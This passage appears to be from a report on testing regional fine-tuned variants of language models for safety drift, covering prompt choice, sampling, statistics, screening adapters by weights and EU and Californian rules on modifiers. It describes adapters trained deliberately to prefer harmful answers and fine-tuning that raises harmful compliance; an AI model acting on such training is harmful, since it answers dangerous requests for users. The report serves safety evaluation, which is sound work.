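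Their own twins have a similar weakness. Native or fluent speakers agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones. A developer should have native speakers remove doubtful twins before the test. Otherwise, the test will penalise a cautious variant for good judgement.

### Translated prompts and local ones

The choice of harmful prompts can reverse the result even in English. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama on school mathematics and tested it on four prompt collections. The trained model's final rate of harmful answers was well below its parent's on SORRY-Bench, but higher than its parent's on 500 prompts that GPT-4o had classified as clearly malicious. The mathematics training may have affected borderline and malicious requests differently, a possibility that testing on only one collection would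 not have revealed.

English results also don't predict results in translation. With one set of templates from *How I Aligned Your Model*, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1 per cent of English prompts and an average of 10.7 per cent of translated ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers more often in English, at 11.9 per cent compared with 5.6 per cent in translation.

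Tasawong and colleagues had 600 English prompts machine-translated and then corrected by fluent speakers. Because translated prompts miss local dangers, they also asked native speakers to write prompts about local places, customs and people. The table shows the percentage of safe answers in Southeast Asian languages for three SEA-LION models and the related Google or Meta models.

| Model | Translated prompts | Locally written prompts |
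|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8 | 72.1 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 90.1 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.2 | 84.7 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 94.3 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 | 70.9 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 94.2 | 80.9 |

The nine-billion-parameter SEA-LION looks slightly less safe than its sibling, Google's finished Gemma 2, when tested with translated prompts, but much safer with local prompts. Regional training may well have taught it about local harms.

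The two columns also used different judges. Llama Guard 3 graded the answers to the translated prompts and Gemma 3 27B graded the answers to the local ones, so Gemma 3 graded its own answers in the second column. The reported shares of requests answered are identical for several different models, which looks like a copying error, so the results can't show whether the SEA-LION models became safer by refusing more.

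In the template study, the researchers isolated the effect of local details by filling the same templates, in twelve languages, with either generic or local details and leaving the rest of the wording unchanged. The eight-billion-parameter Apertus gave unsafe answers to 11.2 per cent of prompts with generic details and 13.1 per cent with local ones. For Olmo, the rates were 14.0 and 13.3 per cent. Local details therefore made little difference to how often the models failed.

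The local details made more difference to which requests succeeded. Of the behaviours that at least one kind of prompt elicited, both kinds elicited 45 per cent in one model and 40 per cent in the other. About 45 per cent of the failures that appeared with only one kind of prompt appeared only with local details, so a developer who used translated prompts alone would have missed them.

Some of this disagreement may be unrelated to culture. In the same study, most unsafe answers came from templates that failed with some details but not with others, even when all the details were generic. Comparing two sets of generic details would show how much disagreement to expect from a change of wording alone. A test should fill each template with several sets of details, since using only one set missed roughly half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

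### Seeds and temperature

Randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, and randomness in answering both affect a comparison. The temperature setting controls the randomness in answering. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, while higher settings make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how the training seed and sampling temperature affect safety results. They trained adapters for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral on Dolly and Alpaca, using five random seeds for each combination, and tested them on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. In the most extreme case, two Llama variants that differed only in seed complied with 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. Raising the temperature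 from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for the Llama variants but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

Fraser and colleagues describe both parents as instruction-tuned, but the file names they give belong to the pretrained versions. If they used those files, the study can't measure how much safety training the adapters removed, though the differences between seeds would still be valid.

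The number of training seeds a developer needs to test depends on the claim. Someone who releases a single Thai adapter has to test that adapter, and the results of four unreleased ones trained with other seeds don't matter much. Someone who claims that a training method preserves refusals needs several training runs, as in the study by Hawkins and colleagues.

Sampling several answers to each prompt matters in both cases. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of seven to 12 billion parameters, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts had answers that did not all get the same label. Even at temperature zero, this happened for 5 to 12 per cent, probably because of small rounding differences on the graphics processor and inconsistent judging. Labels were by far the least consistent for requests for copyrighted text and the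 most consistent for self-harm requests.

For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, a single answer matched the majority label 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. A sensible design would run the parent and the variant once at temperature zero and several times at the temperature people will use.

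### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the parent complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests and the variant with 8 per cent. If each model gets its own random set of prompts, the number needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_2 − p_1)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates,

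n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

So the developer needs about 1,050 prompts per model. With 440, the test would detect the difference only about 44 per cent of the time. The developer would need more prompts if the starting rate were higher. For example, telling 30 per cent from 33 per cent takes about 3,750.

Giving both models the same prompts can greatly reduce this number. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and a paired test removes this variation by counting only the prompts on which the models differ. The following example uses 440 prompts.

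| | Parent complies | Parent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Variant complies | 18 | 17 |
| Variant refuses | 4 | 401 |

The parent complies with 22 requests (5 per cent) and the variant with 35 (8 per cent). A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.075, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant. McNemar's test uses only the 17 and the 4:

z = (17 − 4) / √(17 + 4) = 2.84

This gives a p-value of about 0.005, or 0.007 with the exact version of the test, which is better for such small counts. The same answers now give fairly strong evidence of drift.

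A paired test needs roughly 7.84 × D / (p_2 − p_1)² prompts, where D is the share of prompts on which the models differ. If D is 5 per cent, that is about 436 prompts. If the two models' answers were unrelated, D would be 12.2 per cent and the developer would need about 1,060 prompts, so pairing would gain nothing. Random sampling raises D, which is another reason to include a run at temperature zero.

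A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove the variant is as safe as its parent. Suppose only the variant complies with eight of the 440 prompts, and only the parent complies with six others. The measured increase in compliance is only 0.5 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +2.1 points. A developer should decide beforehand how large an increase is acceptable, then check that the whole interval lies below it.

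All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but translations or rewordings of one request are not. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 75 English prompts and their machine translations into five languages. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English prompts and 35 to the 375 translations, a difference with a reported p-value of 0.0013. But the 375 translations come from only 75 requests. If answers to translations of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the 375 answers would carry about as much information as 125 independent ones. A more cautious analysis treats each original request, with all its versions, as one unit.

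Finally, a perfect score leaves room for failures. If a model's true compliance rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 440 independent prompts is (1 − p)^440. This equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/440) ≈ 0.0068

So a true failure rate of about 0.7 per cent is still compatible with a clean result. After n prompts without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts. In Gaikwad's study, the model gave no unsafe answers to 50 plain English requests, and the paper's slightly more cautious formula puts the upper limit at 7.1 per cent. SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts for each of its 44 topics, so a variant that passes all ten could still comply with up to 26 per cent of similar requests.

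## Testing a whole family of variants and who is responsible for it

Comparing one variant with its parent takes a few hundred prompts per language. A developer with a family of variants has to repeat the comparison for each one, possibly in several languages, because people can also prompt a Thai variant in English or Malay.

### How the work grows

Suppose a developer makes 12 variants of one parent model, each for a different language other than English. Testing every variant in all 12 languages takes 144 comparisons, and adding English takes 12 more. Testing each variant only in English and its own language takes 24. The table assumes 440 prompts per comparison and three seeds.

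| | English and own language | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 24 | 144 |
| Test runs with three seeds | 72 | 432 |
| Answers to judge | 31,680 | 190,080 |
| Answers for native speakers to read, at 100 per comparison | 2,400 | 14,400 |
| False alarms expected at a 5% threshold | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 71% | over 99.9% |

Testing the parent model adds little work, since the developer can run it once per language and seed and reuse the answers. For small models, finding native speakers to read the answers is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time, especially when a Thai variant has to be tested in Estonian.

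The false alarms arise because a comparison with no real difference still has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant. About half of them would make a variant look safer than its parent. If the developer tested each seed separately, the expected number would triple, to 3.6 and 21.6, so it is better to combine the seeds into one result per comparison. The chances in the last row also assume that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because all the variants share one parent. If the parent happens to refuse unusually often in a run, several variants will seem to have drifted at once.

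A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0021 for 24 comparisons and 0.00035 for 144. The earlier paired example, with a p-value of about 0.007, would no longer count as drift. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 8 per cent, the developer would need about 850 prompts per comparison for 24 comparisons, or nearly 1,100 for 144, instead of 436.

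Testing in two rounds takes less testing overall. The developer runs all 24 comparisons at the 5 per cent threshold, then repeats only the ones that cross it, using new prompts. The expected number of false alarms that survive both rounds is 24 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.06. The first round still misses a fifth of real increases of that size, but if the second round uses twice as many prompts, it will confirm about 98 per cent of those the first round finds.

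### Testing only part of the family

A developer might test four of the 12 variants and assume that the rest behave similarly. If two of the 12 have drifted, a random sample of four will miss both 42 per cent of the time. If only one has drifted, the sample will miss it two times in three.

Testing such a sample reveals little about the other variants unless they are all very alike. In the study by Hawkins and colleagues, the smallest Llama model drifted in opposite directions in Portuguese and Hindi despite identical training content and settings. A sample can show how a training method usually affects a parent model, but it cannot establish that an untested variant is safe.

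Sampling is more useful for the less common pairings, such as the Thai variant in Estonian. The developer could test each variant in two of the other 11 languages, chosen so that each language comes up twice. This adds 24 comparisons instead of 132. If a variant has drifted in three of those 11 languages, this spot check has a 49 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

### Screening adapters by their weights

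Developers would save a great deal of work if they could tell from an adapter's file whether it makes the model more harmful. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested whether this is possible, using 38 adapters for the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct.

Ten of the adapters were healthy, trained normally on the preferred answers from a collection of conversations. Fourteen came from preference training with the labels swapped, so the model learned to prefer the more harmful answer (eight adapters) or the less helpful one (six). Paul made another ten without training, by calculating a direction from the model's activations and writing it into each adapter's matrices. The last four came from a pilot study.

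An adapter's update can be split into simple patterns, each of which pushes a layer's output in a particular direction with a particular strength. Paul measured the size of each update, how evenly its strength was spread across the patterns, and how closely its directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier then learned to separate healthy adapters from the others.

It classified all 11 held-out adapters correctly. Its AUC was 1.00 (guessing would give 0.5), meaning every drifted adapter received a higher drift score than every healthy one. It also separated the two kinds of swapped-label adapters perfectly.

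The design makes both results less impressive. All the healthy adapters came from ordinary training, not preference training, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method rather than the harm. The comparison between the two swapped-label groups avoids this problem, but it had only five test adapters. Within each group, the adapters apparently differed mainly in how long Paul had trained them, so the test adapters closely resembled the ones the classifier had learned from.

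Paul also gave the models 330 harmful requests. Healthy adapters complied with 11.2 per cent on average, those trained to prefer harmful answers with 26.6 per cent, and those trained to prefer unhelpful answers with 15.3 per cent. Across these 24 adapters, the drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. But nearly all the scores were close to either 0.001 or 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects whether an adapter scored high or low. The unhelpful adapters scored about as high as the harmful ones, although they complied only slightly more often than the healthy ones.

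The screening failed completely on adapters made by a different method. A classifier trained on the swapped-label adapters gave every adapter built from activations a lower drift score than any swapped-label adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. The adapters built from activations made the model produce gibberish, so they may not represent other methods that work, but the screening would still have passed these broken models as healthy.

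All the harmful adapters were made harmful deliberately, whereas a regional developer is looking for accidental damage. A Thai adapter would also differ from a healthy English one because it has learned Thai, and the classifier has no way to distinguish this harmless difference from damage. Another reason for doubt is that Springer and colleagues found no clear relationship between an adapter's overlap with sensitive directions and the harm it did.

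A developer with dozens of tested adapters for one parent model could train a similar classifier on them and use it to decide which new adapters to test first. The size of the update might help when comparing versions from one training run. Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, larger updates almost always went with higher compliance (a rank correlation of 0.99). Neither measure can yet replace testing the model with prompts.

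### Shared tests across languages

If twelve teams each write their own test, nobody can compare the results. A shared test solves this if it covers the right languages and stays the same between runs.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) covers 335 kinds of risk taken from government rules and company policies. Software searches 16 official sources for new rules, and language models turn those rules into new risk categories and write the prompts. The evaluation used two prompts for each risk in each language (English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese), or 670 prompts per language. A judge model scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance.

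Across the 12 models that had room to vary, the average score was 0.03 lower for all four languages combined than for English alone. English makes up a quarter of the combined set, so the gap between English and the other three languages is about 0.04. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score drops from 0.65 in English to an estimated 0.49 in the others. All the non-English prompts are machine translations, so their wording could account for part of the gap.

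The other two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A developer could therefore learn nothing about the weights from these scores. If people can download a regional variant, it should be tested both with and without its filter.

The 670 shared prompts per language would be enough for a fairly sensitive paired comparison of a variant with its parent, but two prompts per risk are far too few to detect a change in any single risk. The test also contains no harmless prompts, so it cannot measure over-refusal.

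The dataset has subsets by jurisdiction, but a developer in Thailand or Kenya would find little local law in the 21 risks added in 2026, because 17 of the 31 clauses they come from are American and six are Chinese. One older category, on disrupting social order, is marked as unique to China. A model that refuses more of these requests scores as safer, though in another country the same refusals might count as censorship. A developer should choose the categories that fit the variant's written list of local rules rather than rely on the total score.

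A test that keeps changing also needs careful version control. Rewriting the English prompts lowered scores by 0.06 on average, more than the average gap between languages, and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 0.20. If a developer tested the parent on the old prompts and the variant on the new ones, the difference in prompts alone could look like serious drift.

National AI safety institutes have run a joint test with more human checking. Singapore's institute led it, and participants included Japan, Kenya, France and the United Kingdom. They gave two open models over 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and judge models labelled the answers. The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the judge models both varied with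 the language and the type of harm.

The exercise compared languages within a model, not regional variants with their parent models. Its main value for testing a family of variants is that it shares out the work, since each institute can supply native speakers of its own language. Under the same arrangement, a developer in Singapore could have Telugu answers checked in India, for example.

### A proposed test plan

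The following plan is a proposal drawn from the evidence in this and earlier sections, not an established standard.

1. Before training, list the intended local changes and set the largest acceptable increase in compliance, over-refusal and honesty errors.
2. Give every variant and the parent a common core of tests in English and the variant's own language, made up of the parts of the minimum comparison that aren't specific to one country.
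3. Add local tests written by native speakers, covering local dangers, local law and the facts that answers on sensitive subjects should contain.
4. Spot-check each variant in two other languages of the family.
5. Where a result exceeds the limit or looks suspicious, repeat the test with new prompts, a second judge and more native readers. If the drift is real, test that variant in all the family's languages.
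6. Release the variant only after testing the exact file or service that people will use, and keep all the answers for later comparisons.

For the family of 12, steps 2 and 4 take 48 comparisons, a third of the full 144. The variants can be compared on the common core, so it doesn't matter that the local tests can't be compared across countries. The plan assumes that drift in English or in the variant's own language is the best warning of drift in other languages. This is not proven, but it seems reasonable because refusals in different languages seem to share a direction in the activations.

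The developer then has to decide when old results stop being valid.

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New parent | Parent and every variant, in full |
| New or retrained module | Every variant that contains it: core and local tests |
| New merge weight or merging method | The merged variant: core and local tests |
| Compression or lower numerical precision | The compressed file: core tests |
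| Local policy, legal documents or filter | The complete service: local tests, plus harmless twins |
| Test prompts or judge model | Parent and variants with the same new version |

In the earlier example of 80 modular variants, a new law module would affect ten variants, a new language module eight, and a new safety module all 80. Testing the new module alone would not be enough, because modules can interact. Even a small change to a merge weight warrants a new test, since refusals may change abruptly. Compression also warrants one, because the refusals of Perplexity's R1 1776 came back when the company rounded the model's weights.

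### When EU law makes a modifier responsible

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone else modifies the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

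The guidelines give a formula for estimating the computation for ordinary large language models, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares two regional adaptations with the threshold. The adapter's training uses 15,000 examples of 500 tokens, each once. The formula somewhat overstates the computation for this training because it doesn't update the frozen weights.

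| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 300% |
| Threshold for a modifier | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Continued pretraining | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| Adapter | 7.5 million | at most 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00015% |

When a modifier trains all the weights, the number of parameters cancels out, so the threshold is a third of the original number of tokens. At the price Nguyen and colleagues paid for training, five trillion tokens would cost nearly two million dollars. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

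A different threshold applies if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute was used to train the parent model. For a parent without systemic risk, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The 100-billion-token example is still well below this, but continued pretraining of the 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION v4 on about 500 billion tokens comes to 8.1 × 10²² FLOP and would exceed it. A modifier's duties can therefore depend on how much the parent's developer has published about its training.

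These rules are hard to apply to merging. Merging itself uses almost no computation, but when assessing whether a model has systemic risk, the guidelines count the computation used to train the weights being merged towards the model's cumulative total. It is unclear whether someone who merges a Thai variant with another company's reasoning model must also count that company's training as part of the modification. If so, a merge that takes minutes could cross the threshold.

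The rules also depend on who makes the variant. If the original provider adapts its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider must keep its documentation up to date. If another organisation makes an identical adapter, it usually has no provider duties under these rules. When a ministry fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ from the EU's AI Office that also ties duties to operational control.

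Even a modifier who crosses the threshold may not have to test refusals. The ordinary duties concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and they cover only the modification. Technical documentation must include evaluation results, but developers of qualifying open-source models don't have to provide it. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce that risk. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about fourteen times what the parent model in the example used.

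The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The threshold isn't in the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, its key changes are new prohibited practices, clarifications of scope and later deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The deadlines matter here because a regional variant may have to be tested as part of a high-risk system, such as one that decides on welfare benefits, even when whoever modified the model has no testing duties under the Act's rules for models.

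### Similar models under the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) allow a provider to do less testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This resembles the problem of a family of variants, and the conditions are fairly demanding:

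- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the systemic risk in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains in capability that don't materially add to the risk.
- No known difference, including in the model's tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

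A model that meets these conditions doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status as safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

A regional variant could refuse less and still meet the second condition, because adaptation often lowers general ability. If the variant also knows less chemistry, for example, it may score no higher on a capability benchmark. The third condition should catch this, but it mentions only "known" differences, and a provider that has never tested its variant in Thai may not know of any. The Code does require a wide safety margin when information is missing. Researchers have often found that fine-tuning changes refusals, so a provider can hardly call such a change unforeseeable.

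Under the Code, providers also run light tests at points they define in advance, such as after a set time or amount of training. If further training materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies, the provider must update its safety report. If the change is deliberate, it must also finish a full assessment before release. The proposed plan works similarly but covers harms that are far more ordinary. The Code always requires assessment of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A variant that gives bad advice in Sundanese about self-harm might not fall under any of them.

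### California's rule on modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, counting any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. The eight-billion-parameter parent used about 139 times fewer operations than that, and neither the adapter nor the continued pretraining adds a noticeable amount.

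For models above the threshold, a developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. The report must list the languages the model supports, but the law doesn't require safety results for each of them. Someone else who trains a small adapter for such a model would probably not count as its developer, because the definition only covers those who have themselves used computation above the threshold.

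The Californian rule could apply to a light modification by a large developer, which a test based on the share of computation would miss. However, it leaves the decision largely to that developer, and its threshold and focus on catastrophic risks exclude nearly all the regional models discussed here.

### The gap between duty and risk

Neither law is based on how a modification changes the model's behaviour. Bach and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B far more likely to give harmful responses by adding an adapter trained on Dolly, a dataset of only about 15,000 examples. A modification of that size uses less than 1/500,000 of the computation that would make someone a provider under the EU guidelines. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on far more text, and its English safety score barely fell. Computation is easy to calculate and check, so it is a convenient way to decide who must do the paperwork,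 but it is a poor guide to which variants need safety tests.

For most regional variants, the duty to test must therefore come from somewhere else. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, examines liability for modified models as well as the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines expressly leave liability aside. Orrick suggests that providers and licensees allocate their responsibilities by contract. A ministry that commissions a variant could require the developer to run the test plan, name the exact parent, hand over the answers and retest after each listed change. A ministry that downloads a finished variant for free may have no such contract and will have to test the variant itself.
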